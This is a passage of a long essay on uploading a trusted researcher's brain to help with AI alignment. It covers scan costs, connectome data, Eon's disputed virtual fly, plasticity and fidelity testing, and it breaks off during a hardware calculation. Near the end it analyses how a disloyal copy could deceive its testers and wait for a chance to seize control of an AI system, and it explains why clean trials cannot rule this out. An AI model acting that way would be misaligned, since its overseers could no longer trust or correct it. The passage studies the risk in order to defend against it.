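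A participant in the dialogue suggested that mass production might cut the price of the microscopes by 20% each time the total number built doubles. Going from one microscope to 600,000 takes 19 doublings, after which each would cost 1.4% of the original price. This estimate is too optimistic, because manufacturers already make the instrument and sell it for $200,000. If they had already built 5,000, only seven doublings would remain, and the price would fall to about a fifth of that.

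Schons expects the cost to be much higher than $3 billion. Scaling up from the mouse at current equipment prices, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, since later scans could reuse the microscopes. The cost of later scans matters because a project that wants its researchers to catch each other's mistakes would have to scan several people.

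### Reading the molecules

Dalrymple worried most about the chemistry. He began with a standard argument for ignoring most of the material in a brain. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time chemicals can diffuse no further than across the tiny gap at a synapse, so everything else must happen electrically. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so the computation behind thought takes place in membranes and synapses.

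Dalrymple thought a map of the membranes' shapes and connections would not be enough, though people often conclude that it would. Proteins set into the membranes turn chemical signals into electrical ones, shape the electrical pulse and release the next chemical signal. He guessed that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins behave differently enough to matter, in which case a scan would have to measure how densely each kind covers each part of each neuron. He put the chance that this would block the plan at about 70%, and the chance of trouble with glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, at about 30%.

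Dalrymple saw two ways to label so many proteins. Technicians could stain the expanded tissue with one set of dyes, image it, wash the dyes out and repeat with another set, if the sample survives the washing. Or chemists could join several dyes into one molecule, so that each kind of protein has its own colour code. He said chemistry was his weakness and he was unsure how plausible this was. Repeated staining is closer to current practice. Laboratories can label about five proteins per round and about twenty over several rounds, but every round requires imaging the brain again. Five rounds would raise the number of microscopes needed for a one-year scan from 16,000 to 80,000.

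A project may not have to label proteins throughout the brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, that neurons of the same type behave in roughly the same way, and that a cell's shape reveals its type. Dalrymple doubted this because he thought that much of what people learn is stored as differences in receptor density between synapses. But if the size of a synapse turned out to predict its receptors, a project could label proteins in samples from every brain area, learn the relationship, and scan the rest with X-rays. Testing this would require measuring receptors, so a project would have to solve the labelling problem first whether or not the shortcut works.

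Several commenters also noticed that the speed argument covers only fast reactions, whereas research takes hours or weeks, long enough for slower chemistry to act.

### Fitting the model

With the map in hand, modellers give each neuron an equation. One of the simplest in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + Σ wⱼsⱼ

V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is the level it returns to without input, and τ sets how fast it gets there. Each sⱼ is the activity arriving from another neuron, and each wⱼ is the strength of that connection, negative if it is inhibitory. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track its ion channels. Schons estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values, and that detailed versions often have millions.

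Wiring data shows which w's exist and gives a rough idea of their size. Modellers normally fit the other values to recordings from a living brain, but several different sets of values may fit even good recordings. For example, if two inputs always fire together in the data, strengths of 3 and 1 fit exactly as well as 2 and 2. Their predictions differ only when one of the inputs fires alone, so Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch chosen neurons on and off.

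Sandberg's main worry was the whole cycle of experiment, scan and model. Suppose a team records some tissue, scans it, simulates it, and finds that the simulation disagrees with the recording. The fault could lie in the software, the scan or the recording, or the team could be missing some biological process. AI assistants could speed up the checks on the first three, but he thought that working out what was missing would take deep understanding. He feared that a project would end up adjusting parameters endlessly, and that models would fit the data well despite being wrong.

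Dalrymple proposed practising the scanning and model fitting on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Organoids are thin enough for a microscope to record a whole living one. The team could then slice and scan it, and check whether the model reproduces the recording. The organiser objected that an organoid has no behaviour to check, whereas researchers could test whether an uploaded worm still remembered where to forage.

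For human brains, modellers would have to infer most of the values from structure alone, using relationships learned in animals. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because teams will combine data from many individuals. Generic emulations would be fine for most neuroscience but useless for this proposal, which depends on copying a particular trusted person.

### What researchers have done in animals

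Animal research shows how far each part of the procedure has come. Most of the figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, and the fly's neuron count is from Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000 neurons* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synapse level | Most neurons recorded at once | Behaviour or circuits modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
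| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several times | about half | crawling, simple steering |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 with nerve cord | whole brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands | feeding, grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% | eye movements, responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | about 1 million | part of the visual cortex |
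| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | small samples in patients | large simulations with guessed wiring |

The best optical recordings follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that a whole human brain would need 17 trillion a second, nearly a million times as many. The recording figures also overstate what the field can do, because most of these methods detect calcium, which rises and falls too slowly to show every spike, and sessions last only minutes or hours.

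Mapping the brain's wiring has progressed much further. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent fly and zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For the map to cost a billion dollars, the price would have to fall another 10,000-fold, to about one cent per neuron. The 165-fold drop so far took four decades.

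The complete map of 2024 covered a female fly's brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together. They found that local circuits control many of the fly's behaviours from within the body parts involved, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. On 3 September, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners formally published a map of the male brain and cord, which had first appeared as a preprint. That team's next goals include larval zebrafish, according to Live Science.

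Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years, and OpenWorm volunteers have worked on a simulation since 2011, yet the best models still reproduce only basic movement. Schons attributes this more to missing data than to missing ideas. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second and bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow, so nobody has recorded all 300 neurons at once. But an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues suggests that the wiring alone is also not enough to model the worm. Randi and colleagues (2023) tested how activity passes between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by stimulating neurons with light and watching the others. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because the worm's neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

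### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that works on brain emulation, claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote that the company had combined the fly's wiring with a simple neuron model and used the result to control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and eating.

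Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post published two days later, is much more modest and does not repeat the 91% figure. The company combined models that other laboratories had published. Its brain model, by Shiu and colleagues (2024), has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the fly's real connections. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into movements of the body's 87 joints, and the cycle repeats.

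Eon acknowledges that a real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, that it set some links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity in the video has little effect on what the simulated fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon also says the results do not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, focuses on the controllers. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "go forward" into steps. Eon's model has none of these neurons, and the controllers can already produce walking without them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it met sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The Harvard and Princeton finding about local circuits strengthens this objection,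 because it suggests that much of what makes fly behaviour fly-like happens in the nerve cord, which Eon left out.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues reported in *The digital sphinx* that they had connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about deep learning in models of biology. The parallel with Eon's work is not exact, because reinforcement learning trained the sphinx to behave like a fly, while Eon took its brain model's connections from the fly and relied on training mainly for the body. Even so, if a network based on a worm's connectome can produce convincing fly behaviour, such behaviour is very weak evidence that a brain model is right. A fairer test would be to swap in a scrambled connectome and see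 whether the fly still behaves normally, or to compare activity inside the model with recordings from real flies doing the same things.

Supporters of emulation also objected. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reported that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The field has no agreed standard for judging such a claim, and Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for one.

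### Copying without understanding

Better data may not be enough if nobody understands what the brain is doing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued this in a November 2023 LessWrong post, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Reverse-engineering part of a brain means working out what it computes. Engineers who know this can write ordinary code that does the same job and leave out the biology. Otherwise, they have to reproduce every mechanism that might matter, and they have little idea where to look when the copy doesn't work properly.

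A scan or model could miss many biological mechanisms. A commenter on the dialogue gave the example of the worm, which learns which temperatures to avoid partly through protein signalling inside single neurons. Neither a wiring diagram nor a survey of membrane proteins would show this signalling. The same commenter listed other details that might matter, such as the exact position of each synapse and the subtypes of its receptors, and asked how anyone could know in advance which to leave out. Neuroscientists had similar doubts long before. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* cites a 2013 commentary in which Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what else researchers would need besides the connections.

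The usual reply is that brains tolerate errors. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* noted that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off the numbers. The commenter expected brains to be at least as robust, since they evolved to run on noisy parts. The commenter also argued that every neuron in a worm has its own function, but that neurons become more interchangeable in larger brains and the wiring matters more. If so, emulating a human might require less detail per neuron than emulating a worm.

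Another commenter answered that this works only for independent errors. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs, each wrong by a random 10% or so. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.3%. But if a modeller has misunderstood a receptor and made every input 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too strong, in every neuron that has the receptor. The commenter's example was LSD, which can transform a person's thinking at an estimated ten molecules per synapse. The first commenter replied that LSD also visibly changes the activity of a few neurons in a dish, so a comparison with living tissue would catch such an error early.

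That is a good answer for errors that show up in a dish, but it does not help with processes that need a whole brain, which Thiergart worried about in the dialogue, or with errors that take weeks to build up. It also gives up part of the original position, because a team that finds and corrects its systematic errors one at a time is learning how neurons work, though perhaps not what the brain as a whole computes.

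If Byrnes is right, an emulation project would need the same knowledge that could help someone build brain-like AI, so Sandberg and Koene's claim that emulation need not speed up AI would be wrong.

The worm can't show whether copying a brain requires understanding it, because modellers lack data on the worm as well as understanding. A larval zebrafish may provide a better test. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it behaved, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Once they finish tracing the wiring, modellers can use it to build a copy, fit the copy to some of the recordings and test how well it predicts the rest. If it accurately predicts activity in situations it wasn't fitted to, that would be the first good evidence that copying can work without understanding, at least for a brain of 100,000 neurons over a few hours.

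## What must survive the upload, and how to test it

A copied alignment researcher would have to do good work for months, whereas a model that accurately predicted a zebrafish's brain activity for a few hours would already be a great success for neuroscience. The copy would need working memory, to hold the parts of an argument in mind while checking how they fit together, and long-term learning, to use what it read days earlier. It would also need the original's judgement about which problems matter and which arguments to distrust, enough motivation to keep working through weeks without progress, and values that stay stable while its knowledge and opinions change.

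A copy could lose any of these and keep the rest. People would soon notice if it couldn't follow an argument, but a copy with the original's full ability and slightly different values might look like a complete success.

### From milliseconds to weeks

The brain processes behind these abilities run at very different speeds, and neuroscientists understand the fast ones much better than the slow ones.

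| Timescale | What happens | What a researcher uses it for | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | neurons fire and pass signals across synapses | perceiving, speaking, quick answers | good: the equations have held up for decades, though nobody knows how much detail a copy needs |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | synapses briefly strengthen or weaken after use | probably part of working memory | fairly good: standard models exist |
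| Minutes to hours | synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | remembering this morning's results | partial: models match laboratory experiments but may fail for natural activity |
| Hours to days | genes switch on and cells build proteins that make the changes last | keeping those results in memory | poor: biologists know many of the molecules but not the overall rules |
| Days to weeks | neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones | mastering a new subject | poor |

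The table has no separate row for judgement, motivation and values because they depend on the wiring, on all of these processes, and on hormones and other chemicals that act on whole regions of the brain.

Update rules, the rules by which neurons and synapses change over minutes to weeks, govern everything from the third row down. A well-studied example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If one neuron fires just before another, the synapse from the first to the second gets stronger, and if it fires just after, the synapse gets weaker. In the usual model, the connection strength w changes by

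Δw = +A × e^(−t/τ) if the sending neuron fires t milliseconds before the receiving one

Δw = −B × e^(−t/τ) if it fires t milliseconds after

A and B set the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the time between the two spikes grows. τ is often about 20 milliseconds. Experimenters obtained such curves by making neurons fire in fixed patterns, and nobody knows how well they describe the irregular activity of a thinking brain.

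The timing curves also have no inputs for most of the chemistry that makes memories last. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) describe several of the missing processes. Activity switches genes on and off, moves receptors around and reshapes the cell's internal skeleton, and memories seem to need new proteins between storage and retrieval.

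Researchers can't watch the rules at work in a brain, because the microscopes that show a synapse in full detail need dead tissue and so can't image the same synapse before and after it changes. The most direct alternative is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, kill them at a chosen moment and measure what has changed. Each measurement would show how a neuron of one type, in one state, responded to one set of inputs over a certain time. If each costs $30 to $100, which is a very rough estimate, a million would cost $30–100 million and a hundred million would cost $3–10 billion. Each round would also take months, because the cells need one to three months to mature.

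Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. About a hundred recordings can produce a timing curve for one kind of synapse, but the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and no laboratory has worked out the full rules for even one. Researchers might have to do most of this work only once, since people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their update rules. But the rules also vary from person to person. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. A common variant is associated with better working memory. A project would therefore need to sequence the volunteer's genes, which is easy, and then do the harder work of finding out how her variants affect her neurons.

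### The medallist at the exam door

If the project can't work out the update rules, it gets a frozen emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* reports that Dalrymple compared such an upload with Henry Molaison (patient H.M.), who lost the ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood. His brain could also still change, so he got better at tracing shapes in a mirror with practice, although he never remembered having practised. A frozen emulation couldn't learn even that kind of skill.

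Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about how much a mind in this condition could do. One pointed out that people can answer questions about an upside-down purple tree without having thought of one before, because the brain can recombine what it already knows without changing its synapses. GPT-4, then the leading language model, could do that too. The commenter thought that people, unlike GPT-4, could also work something out over hours, days and weeks, and that this depends on permanent changes to synapses.

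Another commenter asked whether an upload of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, made just before the exam and without synaptic plasticity, would do as well as she would have. The commenter guessed that it would, and recalled a medallist saying that answers seemed to appear suddenly after intense concentration. The first commenter had no strong view about the exam, but replied that the medallist had worked most things out during the months of study beforehand. They added that a copy of the physicist Edward Witten without plasticity would still know far more string theory than GPT-4, but could not write groundbreaking new papers as Witten does.

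Even the exam would be harder for the copy than it sounds, because each of the two sessions lasts four and a half hours and the copy would need its rough notes to remember which approaches had failed in the first hour. Since that exchange, language models have reached gold-medal standard without changing their weights during the exam. This supports the guess about the medallist, but it makes a frozen copy of her less valuable. Alignment researchers mostly do a different kind of work, in which each month's results change what they try the next month.

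Dalrymple expected that any upload he knew how to make would be frozen. He wrote that Yudkowsky thinks this makes such uploads useless for reducing the danger from AI. Dalrymple had no firm opinion, because factored cognition might still make them useful.

### Dividing research into short pieces

If factored cognition works for alignment, operators could split a problem into small pieces, start a fresh run of the frozen emulation for each one and pass the results along in writing.

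There is little direct evidence that people can do hard research this way. Large groups do divide up intellectual work. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of more than ten thousand pages. But each of them spent years learning the subject and remembered their work from week to week, so the example doesn't show that people without lasting memory could have done it.

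Language models provide better evidence that a system can make progress over many hours without updating its connections. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work, yet they can now carry out long programming and research tasks by keeping a record of what they have done and writing notes for later sessions. But a language model can keep hundreds of pages of text directly available. A frozen emulation, like a person, could hold only a few items in working memory and would have to look up the rest.

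Suppose that a frozen emulation works well for an hour before it loses track of its work, and spends the first 15 minutes reading notes at 250 words a minute. Everything it needs to know about the project's earlier work then has to fit into 3,750 words. That may be enough to check one step of a proof, but it is hardly enough to decide whether a two-year research programme has gone wrong. Mistakes in the notes also build up. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving everything important, the chance that 200 handovers in a row do so is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

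A frozen emulation would suit tasks such as reviewing code or looking for errors in a short argument. Operators could start it from the same saved state every morning, so its values could not drift over the months, as a learning emulation's might. This might make it useful for checking other people's research. But someone else would have to choose the problems and notice when results obtained months apart contradicted each other.

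### How small errors could change a person

Unlike an error in a connection strength, which stays the same size, an error in an update rule can grow with every update. Suppose a synapse strengthens 10,000 times and weakens 10,000 times over several hours, each time by 0.5% of its original strength. These changes cancel out. But if the model makes each strengthening 1% too large, adding 0.505% instead of 0.5%, the synapse ends up 50% too strong. Real brains have mechanisms that pull synapses back towards their normal range, and a good model would include them, so this example exaggerates the likely damage. But these mechanisms have their own update rules, which the modellers could also get wrong.

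Drugs give some idea of how small errors in an emulation might change a person. SSRI antidepressants act mainly on one signalling chemical, serotonin, and can alter how people respond to emotional events. Benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, make it harder to form new memories. Sleep loss also impairs learning, partly by interfering with the production of proteins that make memories last. People in all these states can usually still talk sensibly and know who they are. Some patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue to injury can still think and speak, so the brain's fast signalling seems to tolerate a lot of damage. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would therefore probably be coherent, but it might resemble the original person on a drug that never wears off, with different moods and a worse memory.

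The analogy is loose. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibitory signals within minutes, so their effects don't show how sensitive the slow processes are on their own. Doctors also prescribe these drugs because they have noticeable effects, and many other small chemical changes may have none. Linssen and Koene cite genetic studies of more than 200,000 people that found hundreds of locations in the genome linked to intelligence scores, each with a tiny effect. Brains evidently work despite a good deal of molecular variety. Even when a drug has an effect, the change may be acceptable, since millions of people take antidepressants and remain good colleagues.

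In other ways the analogy is too optimistic. A person on a drug still has a complete brain, which can compensate for the disturbance, and the drug wears off. An emulation could have thousands of errors at once, and they would be permanent. Linssen and Koene warn that effects too small to notice individually could interact strongly, and that cheap emulations might develop mental disorders unknown in nature.

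Damage to the frontal lobes can ruin a person's judgement and change how she treats other people while leaving her intelligence test scores almost normal. A copy with a similar fault could pass every exam in its field.

### Filling gaps with machine learning

A scan will leave many of the model's parameters unknown, and machine learning is an obvious way to supply them. Modellers could train a network to estimate something measurable, such as the number of receptors at a synapse, and check its estimates against real tissue. They could also adjust the unknown parameters until the whole model remembers, reasons or speaks as well as it should. In the dialogue, Thiergart suggested a shortcut in which a generative model fills in parts of the brain that nobody scanned. Researchers would then test whether the reconstruction's activity was statistically indistinguishable from recordings. She added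 that the reconstruction might still lack something important that the recordings didn't capture.

In 2026, critics of emulation research argued that every gap filled by training weakens the main reason for trusting an upload, which is that it runs on the mechanisms of a particular human brain. Training a system to be useful is also much easier than training it to be human, so training would tend to find something that works, whether or not brains work that way. The result might behave just like the original for thirty seconds, then gradually turn into someone else as it learned by rules that no human brain uses. A commenter on the dialogue had made a similar point about simplification, arguing that the further engineers depart from the synapses in the scan, the closer they get to a non-human AI with some inspiration from biology, rather than an upload.

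The best reply is that a project can check the copy's mechanisms as well as its behaviour. One participant in the dialogue argued that a project anywhere near success could test whether the copy's responses had the same causes as a living brain's. The participant expected the causes to match, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing. It would be hard to imitate a person in thousands of unrelated situations, and under thousands of artificial disturbances to her neurons, without reproducing most of what goes on in her brain.

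How well this reply works depends on how many values the training can adjust. Suppose modellers already know the form of an update rule and must find ten numbers for each of 500 types of neuron. Laboratories could check those 5,000 values one type at a time. If the modellers instead use a general-purpose network with a billion adjustable values, many different settings will fit the same recordings, and only some will behave like a brain in new situations. The reply also requires a living brain for comparison. Researchers can disturb chosen neurons throughout an animal's brain, but could do very little of this to a human volunteer.

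A cautious project would therefore use machine learning to estimate things it can measure in tissue, not to improve the copy's performance. Training for performance also spoils the tests. If engineers adjust the model until it does well in mathematics, a good mathematics score is no longer evidence that they copied the original's mathematical ability.

### The minimum standard

In the online edition of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set out what a model needs to count as a minimal brain emulation. It must:

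- include approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate map of their connections at the level of synapses;
- distinguish between different types of cell;
- represent each neuron at least as a point neuron, a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires;
- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

They define a whole brain as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. By that definition, a model of a human brain could leave out about four billion neurons, and the effect would depend heavily on which ones.

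Plasticity is not on the list, so a frozen emulation could qualify. Zanichelli and colleagues also deliberately leave out whether an emulation would preserve personality. But their report includes scales that are more useful for the alignment proposal. The plasticity scale runs from completely static connections to full change with growth and pruning, and the learning horizon scale runs from none through seconds and days to years. A research copy would need to be at or near the top of both, have a complete personality profile, and be able to behave correctly in situations unlike those used to build it. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of animal and human brains in ten respects, and none did well in all of them.

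### Recording the original

Because the scan kills the original person, the project has to collect all the data it will compare the copy with beforehand. Linssen and Koene recommend a broad battery of standard tests. One is the N-back task, which tests working memory by having a person watch a series of letters and respond whenever the current one matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier. Another is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how quickly someone changes strategy when the rules change without warning. Linssen and Koene also suggest questions about personal memories and aptitude tests in the person's own field. The copy's results should match the original's even where the original did poorly, so the copy of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

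People don't perform identically from one day to the next, and this normal variation is the natural yardstick. The project would give the original different versions of each test on many days and calculate the standard deviation of her scores, the usual measure of their spread. It would then ask how many standard deviations separate the copy's average from hers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

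n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

sessions with each of them. For a difference of half a standard deviation, n is 63, or about three months of working days. For a fifth of a standard deviation, it is 392. The original would have to spend well over a year taking tests, and nobody could add another session later.

A perfect copy that takes 100 separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, will fail about five by chance. The project should therefore decide in advance how many failures it will accept, and repeat any tests the copy fails. It also needs to set limits on how large a difference it will tolerate, because finding no difference may only mean that it ran too few sessions. Linssen and Koene point out that there is no agreement yet on which tests are necessary or which scores would be good enough.

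The volunteer could also write down several hundred private memories that appear in no letter, diary or message, and mix them with equally plausible invented events. A third party would seal the list so that the modellers could not use it for training. Afterwards the copy would say which events it remembered. Even the original would get some wrong, so she should take the same kind of test on part of the list a few months after writing it. Suppose she recognised 85% of the real events and accepted 5% of the invented ones. A copy with similar figures would almost certainly contain much of her memory, whereas a model that invented plausible memories would accept far too many false ones. If the copy recognised too few real events, the tracing software may have missed synapses, which Linssen and Koene note could look like amnesia for the past.

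### Testing the copy

Some checks could begin before anyone spoke to the copy. Linssen and Koene list measures of network activity, such as how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, and how strongly groups of neurons fire together. Computer settings can distort all of these. A simulation advances in small steps of time, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Engineers can run the same model with shorter steps and more precise numbers, and if the copy's behaviour changes, the original settings were too coarse. Passing this test would show that the computer was solving the equations correctly, but not that they were the right equations.

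The test battery should come next, as soon as possible after the upload. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would itself change people's personality, needs and goals. Testing early helps to separate faults in the copy from an understandable reaction to its new situation, though not completely, because waking up inside a computer is a shock from the first minute.

Old memories and exam scores mostly show whether the scan worked. To test learning, the project would have to have the copy study a subject the original never knew, check what it remembers a day, a week and a month later, and see whether it can use that knowledge to solve problems. To test research ability, the project could prepare two sets of unsolved problems of similar difficulty. The original would work on one set before the scan and the copy would work on the other, because the copy would remember the original's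 work on the first.

Colleagues could notice changes in judgement that standard tests miss. They might read pairs of research notes, one written by the original before the scan and the other by the copy, and guess which is which. If they can't tell, they should be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, 60 or more correct guesses would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. They could also describe the differences they noticed, such as less patience with objections or more confidence than the argument justified. This test only covers what shows up in writing, and a model trained only on the original's behaviour might also pass it.

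Slow changes in personality will not appear in the first week, so the copy should live and work for at least six subjective months while repeating the battery. At five times real time, that would take about 36 days. Several copies could start from the same saved state, and if they all changed in the same direction, a fault in the model would be a likely cause. Living colleagues should take the same tests for six months, since healthy people also change their minds. Nobody could know what the original would have been like half a year later, so the project could only judge whether the copy had changed more than people usually do.

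### Trying it on animals first

Most of this testing should be done in animals before anyone scans a volunteer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the larger report, says that researchers must find out which brain structures are essential in small organisms before moving on to mammals. It estimates that a project to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and might succeed within the decade. In *how far are we from human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, Muir (2026) similarly suggests that a working copy of a small animal's brain may be a few years away. The summary also suggests recording and scanning 5 to 20 insects. This would show how much individuals differ, and so whether a copy resembles its own original more than it resembles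 other members of the species.

Researchers could run a clean test of memory in animals. They could train half of a group of 20 mice on one maze and half on another, then scan and emulate all of them. An observer who didn't know which maze each mouse had learned would try to tell by watching its copy. Someone guessing at random would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The researchers could then teach the copies a third maze and compare their progress over several weeks with that of living littermates. If the copies learned about as well as the littermates, that would be the first good evidence that someone had a mammal's update rules roughly right.

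Sandberg suggested an even earlier test, according to the dialogue. Engineers would take an artificial network that performs a known calculation, translate it into realistic model neurons, fold these into a three-dimensional shape and generate fake scans. They would then test whether their software could recover the calculation. Because they would already know the right answer, they could find which step went wrong. But the fake brain would contain only the biology its designers knew about, so it couldn't reveal a mechanism they had missed.

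Even perfect results in mice would be weak evidence that uploading preserves a researcher's judgement or loyalty. Animals don't do research, and they can't report whether they still care about the same things.

### What 300 clean trials can exclude

Suppose that a copy has gone through all this and behaved well every time. If it fails in a fraction p of situations, the probability that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

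(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the project can rule out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 trials, and 0.01% takes 30,000. These rates may still be too high. A copy that fails on average once in a thousand decisions would have about a 74% chance of passing 300 trials, but a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 important decisions.

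The trials must also be independent, but trials in a test battery often aren't. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios with ten variations each, a copy that handles one variation well will probably handle the others too. When results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The limit then rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

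Emulation does make it easier to run many trials. Operators could restart a copy from the same saved state thousands of times, each time in a different situation and with no memory of the earlier runs. With enough computers and scenarios, 30,000 trials might be possible. That would help a great deal in detecting ordinary faults, such as careless reasoning or sudden despair.

It would help much less with disloyalty. A copy that had come to want something different from its employers might have no reason to act on it for years, until it had real control over something important and a good chance of getting away with it. Suppose that one trial in a hundred convincingly presents such an opportunity. Then 297 of 300 clean trials show only that the copy behaves well when it has nothing to gain from behaving badly, and the other three rule out only failure rates above 63%.

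The copy would also be an expert in how AI systems might deceive their testers, and it would know that its future depended on the results. Suppose the project is initially 90% confident that the copy is loyal, and that a loyal copy would always pass while a disloyal one would have a 99% chance of passing. By Bayes' rule, the confidence after a pass is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 90.1%. Months of testing would have raised it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the project would still have to watch the copy after it passed.

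Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Perfect fidelity also wouldn't guarantee that the upload could be trusted. Colleagues trust the original researcher because of how she has behaved in ordinary life, but she has probably never been able to run hundreds of copies of herself or had an opportunity to seize control of a powerful AI system. A perfect copy would face those temptations with the same untested character.

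## Hardware, speed and running cost

The program that runs an uploaded brain repeats the same steps for each fraction of a millisecond of simulated time. It calculates every neuron's voltage, finds the neurons that have just fired, and delivers their signals to the neurons they connect to. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so engineers would have to divide the work among thousands of chips.

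Four things can hold up the loop. The chips may be too slow at arithmetic, or have too little memory to store the state of every synapse. They may also take too long to move data between memory and the processor, a limit called memory bandwidth, or spend most of their time waiting for signals from other chips.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a brain simulation would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. The range is wide because they did not know how much biological detail a copy needs, and nobody knows today either. Chips have since improved far more at arithmetic than at moving data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. A large brain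 simulation therefore tends to reach the limits of memory or communication before those of arithmetic speed.

### From 10¹⁹ operations to 20,000 chips

Zanichelli and colleagues use two reference models. The simple one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither includes long-term plasticity, so both describe frozen emulations.

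In 2026, critics of emulation worked out what the detailed model would need in real time. They took the costs of one neuron and one synapse from the report's public data, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, released for anyone to use. An AI model drafted much of the critics' arithmetic, so it is worth going through step by step. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second:

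synapses: 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ a second

neurons: 86 billion × 345 operations × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ a second

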